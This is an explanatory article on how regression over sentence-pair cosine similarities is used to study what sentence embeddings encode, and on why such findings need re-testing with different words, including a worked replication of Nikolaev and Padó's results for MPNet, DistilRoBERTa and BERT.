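# Re-testing findings about language model representations on sentences with different words

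## What is a regression-based finding about a model's representations?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings, each of which can represent a single word or a whole sentence. The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers have to find out indirectly what a sentence embedding reflects, such as the sentence's topic, verb, or punctuation. One way is to write many sentences that follow the same pattern, measure how similar their embeddings are, and fit a linear regression that relates the similarity of two embeddings to what their sentences have in common. A typical result is that sharing a subject makes two sentences' embeddings more similar than sharing a verb does.

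### Sentence embeddings and their similarity

The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models have a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025). Each token starts with a fixed embedding, which the layers of the network then adjust based on the surrounding tokens. The network outputs one embedding per token, so a long sentence produces more embeddings than a short one. To compare sentences, researchers need a single list of numbers for each one, always of the same length.

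The simplest way to get one is token averaging. If a sentence has $n$ tokens with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its sentence embedding is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Mean Pooling Works* that averaging token embeddings, the standard method, keeps their centre but discards how they spread around it, so two texts with quite different tokens can end up in nearly the same place. They scored this loss from 0 to 1 on pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT, an early and much-studied language model from Google, averaged 0.396, while one encoder that other researchers had trained further from BERT averaged 0.018. However, one descendant of MiniLM, a smaller model, did worse than MiniLM itself. Averaging still preserves some context, because each token's embedding depends on its neighbours. Nastase and Merlo (2025) found in *Testing the assumptions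 about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* that, in four models of the BERT family, the embedding of one random token lay very close to the average for its whole sentence.

Plain averages of BERT embeddings captured sentence meaning poorly. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared them with human similarity ratings on seven test collections and found a mean rank correlation of 0.55. Averages of GloVe embeddings, an older kind that gives each word the same numbers in every context, reached 0.61. Reimers and Gurevych then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on about a million sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, which raised the correlation to 0.75. An encoder fine-tuned so that sentences judged similar in meaning get similar embeddings is called a sentence transformer.

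A widely used sentence transformer is Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which represents a sentence with 768 numbers. Its developers fine-tuned it on more than a billion pairs of texts, including Reddit comments and duplicate questions, by training it to match one text in a pair to the other from a random batch of texts. It still averages its tokens at the end, so when a study compares "BERT with token averaging" to a sentence transformer like this one, the difference that matters is the training.

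The usual measure of how alike two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

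A high cosine similarity between two text embeddings may come from shared meaning, a loosely related topic or token overlap alone, as Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. Regression is one way to separate these possible causes, but it needs suitable sentences.

### Why researchers build the sentences

A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, and the words that can go in a slot are its fillers. Nikolaev and Padó (2023) used several templates in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*. The simplest has a determiner ("a" or "the"), a subject (cat, dog, artist, teacher, planet, star, wind or rain), an adverb ("quickly" or "slowly"), a verb ("appears", "vanishes", "stops" or "moves") and a punctuation mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark). Taking every combination gives 2 × 8 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 256 sentences,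 such as "The dog quickly vanishes!" The full list of fillers used to build such a collection is its word set.

Template sentences suit these regressions better than sentences sampled from books or the web, because in real text the words in different slots are correlated. Two sampled sentences with the verb "barks" will usually also have the same subject, so a regression has little evidence for which of the two made them similar. In a template, every noun appears with every verb equally often. Nikolaev and Padó call this statistical independence of the features "a crucial prerequisite" for their regressions.

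A method can also score well on natural text for the wrong reason. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier test of whether sentence embeddings preserve word order. Averages of fixed word embeddings scored 70% on its yes-or-no questions, although averaging discards word order. The score must have come from the tendency of some English words to precede others. Ettinger and colleagues therefore generated thousands of their own sentences from a handful of words, using nouns for people and verbs that could go with any of those nouns.

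That economy makes the sentences plainer than real ones, which Nikolaev and Padó concede, though they defend simple sentences as a reasonable first step. It also makes the vocabulary tiny. In their simplest collection, all the information about subjects comes from eight nouns.

### The pair regression

The unit of analysis is the pair of sentences. A collection of $n$ sentences contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 256 sentences give 32,640. Each pair is one row of data. The outcome is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the predictors are variables that take the value 1 if the sentences share a property and 0 if they don't. SameSubj is 1 when the subjects are identical, SameVerb is 1 when the verbs are (Nikolaev and Padó write SamePred, for "predicate"), and so on for each slot that varies. With only those two slots the regression is

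$$z_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{SameSubj}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{SameVerb}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the z-scored cosine of sentences $i$ and $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the equation fails to predict. Linear regression picks the values of $\beta$ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

Z-scoring the cosines means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This helps because encoders use different ranges of the scale. Nastase and Merlo found that cosines for tokens within a sentence were widely spread in BERT but clustered around a higher average in three later models. A gap of 0.05 may be large for one encoder and trivial for another, and z-scoring expresses both gaps in standard deviations. Some studies z-score the predictors too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data,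 and Scale* (2025), for example, z-transforms every variable in its regressions to make the coefficients easier to compare. Predictors that are all 0 or 1 are already on a common scale.

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the expected difference, in standard deviations of cosine similarity, between pairs that share a subject and pairs that don't, when the pairs are alike on the other predictors. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the expected value for pairs that share nothing. It is normally negative because such pairs are less similar than average. It matters little for the interpretation, and Nikolaev and Padó omit it from their tables.

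R-squared is the share of the variation in the cosines that the fitted equation accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between particular words. "Cat" and "dog" are closer in meaning than "cat" and "planet", but SameSubj is 0 for both pairs, so the regression cannot distinguish them.

### An invented example

The nouns "dog" and "teacher" and the verbs "sleeps" and "waits" make four sentences, which form six pairs. The cosines below are made up for illustration.

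| Pair | SameSubj | SameVerb | Cosine | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sleeps / The dog waits | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| The teacher sleeps / The teacher waits | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| The dog sleeps / The teacher sleeps | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| The dog waits / The teacher waits | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | −0.8 |
| The dog sleeps / The teacher waits | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.6 |
| The dog waits / The teacher sleeps | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | −1.2 |

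The last column is each pair's cosine minus the mean cosine (0.60), divided by the standard deviation (0.10, calculated with a divisor of six). For the first pair, this is (0.76 − 0.60) / 0.10 = 1.6.

The pairs fall into three groups and the equation has three numbers to choose, so the best fit reproduces the average of each group exactly. Those averages are 1.3 for the pairs with the same subject, −0.4 for the pairs with the same verb and −0.9 for the pairs with nothing in common. From there the coefficients are subtractions:

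- intercept: −0.9
- SameSubj: 1.3 − (−0.9) = 2.2
- SameVerb: −0.4 − (−0.9) = 0.5

On the original cosine scale the same two coefficients are 0.22 and 0.05. Z-scoring changed the unit and left their ratio alone.

The squared z-scores add up to 6, and the squared distances of the z-scores from their group averages add up to 0.68, so R-squared is 1 − 0.68/6, or about 0.89.

A coefficient describes an average over sentence pairs, so individual pairs can go against it. For example, the SameVerb coefficient is positive, but "The dog waits" and "The teacher waits", which share a verb, have a lower cosine (0.52) than "The dog sleeps" and "The teacher waits" (0.54), which share neither noun nor verb.

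The example is also too small to test whether the effects are additive. No two sentences in it share both the subject and the verb, because they would be the same sentence. In Nikolaev and Padó's 256 sentences, two can share both and still differ in the adverb. Their five slots allow 31 patterns of sharing, and the regression has only six numbers to fit them all. A high R-squared there is therefore considerably stronger evidence that the effects are additive than it is here.

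### What the numbers support

Given coefficients of 2.2 and 0.5, a researcher would write something like "this encoder weights subjects more than verbs". Nikolaev and Padó similarly conclude that sentence transformers "pay considerably more attention to subjects than to predicates". Such wording is shorthand for the claim that, among sentences built from this template with these fillers, sharing the subject raises the cosine more than sharing the verb does. This claim describes the encoder's embeddings but doesn't explain how the encoder produced them.

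A regression-based finding is a claim about how strongly a model's representations reflect one feature compared with others. Regression adds this comparison to an older, related technique called representational similarity analysis, in which researchers tabulate the distances a hypothesis predicts and correlate them with the distances between embeddings. Papadimitriou and Prince did this for parts of speech, with a distance of 0 between two words of the same class and 1 between words of different classes. They advise comparing the resulting correlations with one another rather than treating them as absolute measures of what the embeddings contain. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* that the conventional form of this analysis takes the predicted distances as given, whereas regression estimates a weight for each feature. A pair regression keeps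 the pairwise distances and estimates the weights for subject, verb and adverb together in one equation.

A small coefficient doesn't show that the information is missing from the embeddings. The SameVerb coefficient, for example, can be near zero even when the verb is easy to recover from the embedding. Nastase and Merlo compared token averages with another common sentence embedding, that of a special marker token that stands for the whole sentence. In two of their four models, the two kinds of embedding were almost at right angles, but classifiers trained on either kind did about equally well on a range of linguistic tasks. They conclude that linguistic information sits in weighted combinations of an embedding's numbers, which the cosine doesn't detect.

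Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A recent example is *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which probes for grammaticality. A probe's accuracy measures how well a property can be read out of the embeddings, while a coefficient in a pair regression measures how much sharing the property changes the cosine between two embeddings.

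The shorthand also omits the specific words tested. "Subjects" and "verbs" are grammatical categories, but the data in the invented example were "dog", "teacher", "sleeps" and "waits". A lexical replication tests whether the finding depends on the words by refitting the regression with a new word set, while keeping the encoder, sentence template and predictors the same. For the invented example, one might replace the nouns with "horse" and "pilot" and the verbs with "coughs" and "leaves", compute and z-score six new cosines, and compare the new coefficients with 2.2 and 0.5. Nikolaev and Padó report doing this for all their regressions; in the 256-sentence collection, the replacements for "cat", "dog" and the other nouns included "wolf", "fruit", "building" and "lightning". The less the coefficients, their order and the conclusion change between word sets, the more stable the finding is.

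## Why does a finding need to be checked with different words?

The size of the SameVerb coefficient depends on which verbs the researcher chose. If the verbs are close in meaning, two sentences with different verbs still have similar embeddings, so sharing the verb adds little similarity. Nikolaev and Padó warn that this can considerably reduce the measured effect of the verb, and that encoders can react idiosyncratically to particular words. They don't give a formula, but two assumptions are enough to derive one.

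### From fillers to coefficients

The first assumption is that a sentence embedding is the sum of one vector per slot, so "dog" contributes the same vector whichever verb follows it. The second is that all the sentence embeddings have roughly the same length $L$. The collection must also contain every combination of fillers, as the 256 sentences do.

When two embeddings have the same length, their cosine depends only on the distance between them:

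$$\cos(s_i, s_j) = 1 - \frac{\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2}{2L^2}$$

This follows from expanding the square, which gives $\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 = 2L^2 - 2\, s_i \cdot s_j$.

If two sentences differ only in their verbs, which have vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$, everything else cancels in the subtraction and the cosine is $1 - \lVert v_a - v_b \rVert^2 / 2L^2$. If the subjects also differ, with vectors $u_c$ and $u_d$, the squared distance has one term for the verbs, one for the subjects and a cross term, $2(u_c - u_d)\cdot(v_a - v_b)$. The cross term can be large for a single pair of sentences, but it averages to zero over the collection because for every pair like "The dog sleeps" and "The teacher waits" there is a pair like "The dog waits" and "The teacher sleeps", whose cross term has the same size and the opposite sign.

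On average, then, each slot in which two sentences differ lowers their cosine by a fixed amount, and the regression recovers these amounts. Before z-scoring, the coefficient for slot $k$ is

$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{L^2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,\underset{a \neq b}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert v_a - v_b \rVert^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ run over the different fillers of that slot. In words, the "same word" effect is proportional to half the average squared distance between the slot's fillers. That quantity is also the variance of the fillers' vectors, summed over the embedding's entries. Under these assumptions, "the encoder weights subjects more than verbs" means that the vectors of the chosen nouns are more spread out than the vectors of the chosen verbs.

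Real encoders only approximate this formula, because "dog" doesn't contribute exactly the same vector before "sleeps" as before "waits". Nikolaev and Padó found that in sentences with a subject and an object, the combined effect of the two nouns was roughly the sum of their separate effects. Their regressions fitted less well for sentences like "Abandoning the plan was a big mistake", and they suspect that the embeddings of such sentences are harder to explain as sums of individual words.

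A sentence transformer should give "The dog starts" and "The dog begins" similar embeddings. The coefficient for the verb slot would therefore be near zero if the slot were filled with such pairs, and much larger for the same encoder if the verbs were unrelated. Nikolaev and Padó never filled a slot with synonyms, which they list as a limitation, so they can't tell whether their encoders respond to a word's identity or to its meaning.

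The formula also suggests an objection to their main finding. Their eight nouns come from four different fields (animals, people, heavenly bodies and weather), while their four verbs form two pairs of opposites. The nouns may therefore be further apart than the verbs, and a different choice of words might have reversed the result. Nikolaev and Padó tried to prevent this by choosing nouns of similar frequency for simple, concrete things, so that the nouns would be at least as interchangeable as the other words. But the coefficient depends on distances inside the encoder, which can't be determined from a word list.

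The number of fillers also matters. A slot with $m$ fillers has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of different fillers, so the 256 sentences give one pair of adverbs, six of verbs and 28 of nouns. The adverb coefficient therefore reflects only the distance between "quickly" and "slowly". The noun coefficient reflects 28 distances, but they come from only eight words. Each noun is in seven of the pairs, so one unusual noun affects a quarter of the distances.

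If the $m$ fillers were random draws from a normal distribution, the relative standard error of their variance would be inversely proportional to $\sqrt{m-1}$. By this rough calculation, a coefficient from two fillers would be $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times as uncertain as one from eight, regardless of the number of sentences.

### How z-scoring ties the slots together

Z-scoring divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the slots, so new fillers in one slot also change the coefficients of the others.

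The numbers below are invented. Each row represents four sentences with the nouns "dog" and "teacher" and two verbs, and only the verbs change from row to row. The embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between the two nouns is always 0.20, and the cross terms are zero.

| Verbs | Squared distance between verbs | SameSubj, raw | SameVerb, raw | Standard deviation of cosines | SameSubj, z-scored | SameVerb, z-scored |
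|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks, strolls | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| sleeps, waits | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| sleeps, attacks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In the last row, pairs that share the noun have a cosine of 0.70, pairs that share the verb have 0.90, and pairs that share neither have 0.60. The raw coefficients are therefore 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 for the subject and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for the verb. Dividing these by 0.125 gives 0.8 and 2.4, respectively.

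The nouns and their embeddings are identical in all three rows, yet the z-scored SameSubj coefficient falls from 2.3 to 0.8. Someone who compared only the z-scored values would think the subject effect had become much weaker, but the coefficient fell because the verbs' embeddings were farther apart. They would also miss a real change if new words doubled all the squared distances in every slot, because the raw coefficients would double and the z-scored ones would stay the same.

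Z-scoring doesn't affect the ratio of SameVerb to SameSubj, so that ratio is safer to compare between word sets than either z-scored coefficient alone. It still varies fifteenfold, from 0.2 in the first row to 1 in the second and 3 in the third. This variation is purely because of the verbs, and it reverses the conclusion about which slot matters more.

Even the number of fillers affects the unit. If the subject alone determined the cosines and all the nouns were equally far apart, the z-scored SameSubj coefficient would be about 3.1 in a collection of 256 sentences with eight nouns, and 2.0 in one with two nouns. Pairs share a subject less often when there are more nouns (12% of pairs with eight, 50% with two), so the same raw difference in cosine produces a smaller standard deviation and a larger coefficient. A replication with more or fewer fillers per slot would change the z-scored coefficients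 even if the encoder treated the new words exactly like the old ones.

### Why a small p-value gives no warning

Nikolaev and Padó report p < 0.001 for every coefficient from their 256 sentences. A p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the true value were zero. The usual calculation for a linear regression treats every row of data as independent evidence. With 32,640 rows, almost any difference reaches p < 0.001. For the sentence transformer *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the usual formula gives the subject coefficient a standard error of only about 0.01.

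The rows are far from independent. Each sentence appears in 255 pairs. The nouns "cat" and "dog" are paired in 32 × 32 = 1,024 sentence pairs, and the same distance between them affects the cosine in every one. The collection contains 28,672 sentence pairs with different subjects, but only 28 distances between nouns, each repeated 1,024 times. The repetition is greater for adverbs, because all 16,384 sentence pairs with different adverbs depend on the single distance between "quickly" and "slowly". Apart from determiners and punctuation marks, the 32,640 rows contain information about only 14 words.

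A researcher could make the p-values smaller without adding a noun or a verb. Writing two versions of each sentence, one ending in "here" and the other in "there", would double the collection to 512 sentences and quadruple the pairs to 130,816. If the regression fitted equally well, the standard errors would fall by about half, but the researcher would have learned nothing more about subjects or verbs in general.

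Psychologists ran into the same problem, which Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. He illustrated it with a thought experiment that Coleman had proposed in 1964, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells it. One researcher believes that people do some task, such as spelling, better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. Suppose that both are wrong and there is no difference. The first researcher tests many people on a random sample of nouns and verbs and finds a significant advantage for nouns. The second does the same with different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

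Both results hold for the words that were tested. The first researcher's nouns are easier than the first researcher's verbs, and testing more people would confirm it. The error is generalizing from those words to nouns and verbs in general. In statistical terms, a fixed effect is the same across the whole population of interest, while a random effect varies within it. Both researchers treated people as a random effect but words as a fixed effect, as if any other words would have given the same result.

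The thought experiment applies almost unchanged to pair regressions, with sentence pairs taking the place of participants in the calculation. Suppose that, overall, an encoder spreads out English nouns and English verbs equally. One team happens to choose eight scattered nouns and four similar verbs, and another happens to choose similar nouns and scattered verbs. Each team gets a clear ranking with p < 0.001, but the two rankings contradict each other.

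Collecting more data without adding new stimuli makes the error more likely. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, give a deliberately silly example. Many laboratories show people pictures of landscapes and houses and time how fast they recognise the landscapes. Each laboratory uses its own pictures and also records whether each image file has an odd or an even number of bytes. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory finds a statistically significant difference between odd and even files. Half find that people respond faster to the even ones, and half find the reverse. This happens because one group of pictures in each set is slightly easier by chance, and with enough participants even a small difference becomes significant.

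In 1976, Forster and Dickinson used simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* to estimate how often such false positives occur. In extreme cases, two tests that psychologists commonly used exceeded the intended error rate at least tenfold, so a researcher who meant to accept a 5% risk of a false positive would run a risk of 50% or more.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that researchers still commit a version of the fallacy when they generate one answer per prompt and treat it as typical. They collected 100 answers for each combination of 12 models and 10 prompts. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt explained 34% of the variance in how many ideas an answer contained, and the prompt explained 4%. They point out that an analysis that leaves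 out a source of variation attributes that variation to the factors it does include. In the same way, a pair regression with no term for individual words attributes the distances between its particular nouns to "subject".

A small p-value in a pair regression does support the narrower claim about these words in this template.

### Results that changed with the words

The argument so far shows only that a result could depend on its words. Several older studies found cases where one did.

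The test most similar to a pair regression is a social bias test in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which also used cosine similarity and template sentences. The paper put words into frames with little meaning of their own, such as "This is ___", and tested whether, for example, sentences about mathematics were closer to sentences with male terms, and sentences about the arts closer to sentences with female terms. A second test replaced mathematics with science. The two tests should give similar results, since both contrast a technical field with the arts.

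The two tests agreed for averages of GloVe embeddings, with p = 0.00001 in both. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 with the first set of words and 0.14 with the second. It went from 0.12 to 0.001 for GenSen, another encoder of the time, and from 0.89 to 0.0001 for OpenAI's first GPT model. A researcher who ran only one test on any of these three models would have reported either a clear bias or no evidence of one, depending on the word list. May and colleagues concluded that the biases they found may not extend beyond the specific words and sentences they tested.

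A large gap between p-values can come from only a moderate difference in effect size. May and colleagues also suggest explanations other than the words, including that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these encoders. If so, that would be a problem for pair regressions too.

Their GloVe results also show how extra sentences can shrink a p-value. When they compared single words, the two tests gave p-values of 0.016 and 0.01. Putting the same words into several templates brought both down to 0.00001. GloVe ignores context, so the templates added sentences but no new information about the words.

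*Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) tested BERT on subject-verb agreement. The study hid the verb and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the correct form, for example "runs" rather than "run" in "The cat that chases the mice runs". Earlier work had found that BERT did well on sentences like this. Lasri and colleagues kept the sentence patterns but replaced the words at random with others of the same grammatical class, which produced nonsense such as "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". They tested 10,000 such sentences for each pattern. Guessing would have scored 50%.

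In most simple patterns BERT's accuracy barely fell, but it dropped close to chance in patterns where a noun of the other number, like "mice" in the example, stood between subject and verb. Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in these patterns. Replacing the subject made little difference. Accuracy fell most when they replaced words near the verb, including words in the embedded clause, which have no grammatical bearing on the agreement. So the earlier finding held for sensible sentences with familiar combinations of words, and the structure alone couldn't explain it. BERT might still have passed a lexical replication, which is a milder test because it exchanges sensible words for other sensible words.

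*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) measured how much results vary from one set of new words to another. The researchers trained four small neural networks on an artificial language to judge the logical relation between two sentences. The language had familiar words like "all", "some" and "don't", plus nouns and verbs in blocks of six each. After training on 20 blocks, the networks scored 93% to 96% on new sentences made of known words, and the standard deviation between blocks was below one percentage point.

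Goodwin and colleagues then tested the networks on 20 blocks of new nouns and verbs. Some questions could be answered without knowing the words, since "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other whatever a blicket is. On such contradictory pairs, the four networks averaged between 24% and 91%, with a standard deviation between blocks of 11 to 20 percentage points. Training on 185 blocks raised the lowest average to 74%, but the standard deviation was still 12 to 18 points. The blocks differed only in their words, so a test on a single block could have given a score far from the average. However, the new words were random vectors that the networks had never trained on, so scores probably varied more than they would between two lists of common English nouns.

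These systems are all old, but the problem also appeared in GPT-4, a much larger model. Ball and colleagues asked it to count how often one word appeared in a list made up of two repeated words. With lists of 20 items, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 random lists, which by the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. With lists of 10 items, accuracy was nearly the same for the two word pairs, at 89.0% and 91.2%. The effect of the words therefore depended on the length of the list, which would have been hard to guess in advance.

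Studies from 2025 and 2026 have more mixed results. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), language models did better on grammars with hierarchical rules than on grammars whose rules depend on word order. When the researchers replaced every word with an invented one and repeated the experiments, the gap shrank significantly but remained in all the models.

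*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one pattern that didn't carry over to invented words and one that did. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun ("the asleep child"). Models showed this pattern for familiar adjectives but, unlike people, didn't extend it to invented ones. The paper acknowledges that models may not treat the invented adjectives as part of the same class, which could explain the result. In a second experiment, on how context changes the interpretation of a noun, models behaved much as people do, even with invented words.

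*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) is a clearer counterexample. The researchers trained models to reason with statements made of invented words, then tested them with different invented words. Accuracy hardly changed with these new words of the same kind, but it fell considerably with a new kind of word, symbols like "x2435", on which the best model reached 87%.

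Word choice also affects results in research on representations, which is closer to what a pair regression studies. A structural probe tries to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's embeddings. According to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), probes perform worse when the vocabulary is more diverse, even after a regression accounts for how far apart the related words are. The paper concludes that what the probe finds depends on specific words rather than on abstract syntax. That conclusion may be too strong, since a more varied vocabulary could make the probe's task harder even if the model did represent syntax abstractly. Still, the result means that a probe's score on one vocabulary is a weak guide to its score on another.

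*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how similarly different models represent the same text. Agreement between models was highest for natural sentences. It fell to 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, and to 0.34 for sentences that kept their structure but had invented content words. Removing familiar words therefore reduced agreement slightly more than removing structure did. Lists of invented words still reached 0.31, which means much of the agreement doesn't depend on familiar words or sentence structure.

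Some researchers now plan for the problem from the start. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how a model handles agreement, keeps the sentence pattern fixed and includes one test with 13 new subject nouns, such as "lawyer" and "nurse", and another with 36 new verbs. Because each test changes only one kind of word, researchers can tell whether the nouns or the verbs caused a change in the result.

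A difference in results between two sets of words can be misleading. GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning, took 100 school problems and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The original study found that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allowed each problem its own difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change. The new numbers also tended to be larger, so the variants changed the arithmetic as well as the wording. Accounting for this removed the effect in half of those 8 models. New fillers in a sentence template can also differ unintentionally from the old ones, for example by being rarer or longer, and a coefficient may change for that reason.

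### Why not include every word in the regression?

If the particular words cause the problem, one could give each pair of words its own predictor. For the 256 sentences, 28 variables would replace SameSubj, one for each pair of different nouns, and 6 would replace SameVerb, one for each pair of different verbs. The regression could then distinguish close nouns from distant ones, and its R-squared would rise.

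Nikolaev and Padó reject this solution because it "defeats the purpose of identifying structural patterns". The 28 new coefficients would describe eight nouns in detail. To say anything about subjects in general, the researcher would have to average them, and in a balanced collection like this one the average is just the old SameSubj coefficient with its sign reversed. Predictors for combinations of words would add more detail of this kind, until there was one predictor for every sentence pair. R-squared would then be 1, and the regression would just reproduce the encoder's output.

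The detailed version is still useful as a diagnostic. If the 28 coefficients differ widely, the average depends heavily on which nouns were included, and another eight could easily give a different answer. A mixed-effects model is a compromise that treats the words as a sample from a larger population. But both methods use only the original eight nouns, so neither can measure how far apart the encoder places "wolf", "fruit" and "lightning" until someone tests it on sentences containing those words.

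## What happened when a study was rerun with new words?

Nikolaev and Padó fitted their regressions once with the original words and again with replacements. Their main result, that sharing a noun raised similarity more on average than sharing a verb did, held for both sentence transformers they tested. For plain BERT, several rankings changed when they replaced the words.

The two sentence transformers were *all-mpnet-base-v2* (MPNet) and *all-distilroberta-v1* (DistilRoBERTa). DistilRoBERTa's developers built it on a smaller copy of the language model RoBERTa and fine-tuned it in the same way as MPNet. The third encoder was *bert-large-uncased*, a version of BERT without that fine-tuning. Nikolaev and Padó averaged its token embeddings. They included BERT's two special marker tokens because punctuation dominated the average without them.

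They tested six types of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | A planet slowly moves. | 256 | 32,640 |
| Transitive | The robot quickly chases the star. | 672 | 225,456 |
| Long modifier | The cat whose photo was in the papers slowly meets the hippo. | 1,440 | 1,036,080 |
| Three actions | The man chases the cat, meets the hippo, and draws the rat. | 400 | 79,800 |
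| Gerund subject | Abandoning the plan was a big mistake. | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| Ditransitive | The cat secretly sells the giraffe to the rat. | 540 | 145,530 |

They concluded that sentence transformers mainly respond to which nouns name the participants in the event a sentence describes. Shared verbs, adverbs and long modifiers matter less, and it makes little difference which noun is the subject and which is the object.

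To guard against the effects of word choice, Nikolaev and Padó picked interchangeable nouns, refitted the regressions with new words, and used BERT as a comparison. Averaging BERT's token vectors gives every token the same weight, so if two adverbs were nearly synonymous, the adverb coefficient should be small for BERT too. But the coefficients ranked very differently in BERT and in the sentence transformers, which Nikolaev and Padó took as a sign that word choice played only a minor role.

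### The intransitive sentences

The original intransitive sentences used eight nouns, four verbs and two adverbs, and the replication replaced all of them. The new verbs were "stabilizes", "bursts", "grows" and "shrinks", and the new adverbs were "suddenly" and "predictably". In the table below, each cell has the original coefficient followed by the replication's.

| Predictor | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
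|---|---|---|---|
| SameSubj | 2.26 → 2.15 | 2.40 → 2.17 | 1.27 → 0.65 |
| SameVerb | 0.74 → 1.02 | 0.61 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.49 |
| SameAdv | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.45 → 0.96 |
| SamePunct | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.84 → 0.64 |
| SameDet | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.37 → 0.26 |
| R-squared | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

The five coefficients keep the same order in both sentence transformers. In BERT, the adverb's coefficient moves from fourth place to first, ahead of the subject's.

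Nikolaev and Padó don't give a numerical measure of stability, but two can be calculated from their coefficients. The average change in a coefficient between the original study and the replication, ignoring sign, is 0.10 for MPNet, 0.14 for DistilRoBERTa and 0.31 for BERT. The correlation between the original and replication coefficients is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.19, respectively.

BERT's low correlation is mostly due to the adverb coefficient. The correlation for the other four coefficients is 0.86. Since each word set has only two adverbs, the apparent drop depends largely on the distance between BERT's representations of "suddenly" and "predictably", compared with the distance between "quickly" and "slowly".

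Even in the sentence transformers, the verb coefficient rose with the new words, by 38% in MPNet and 56% in DistilRoBERTa. Sharing a subject had about three times the effect of sharing a verb in MPNet and about four times in DistilRoBERTa with the original words, but a little over twice the effect in both with the new words. The evidence that sharing a subject has a larger effect than sharing a verb is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the gap.

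#### How much of the variation each word explains

A coefficient doesn't show how much of the overall variation in similarity a predictor explains, because that also depends on how often sentences share the property. If a proportion $p$ of pairs share it, the 0-or-1 predictor has variance $p(1-p)$, and multiplying the predictor by its coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the variance by $\beta^2$. The z-scored cosines have a total variance of 1, so when the predictors are independent,

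$$\text{share of variance} \approx \beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

Each subject noun appears in 32 of the 256 sentences, so any sentence shares its subject with 31 of the other 255. So $p$ is about 0.12 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.107. BERT's original subject coefficient is 1.27, so its share is 1.27² × 0.107, or about 0.17.

| Predictor | $p$ | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
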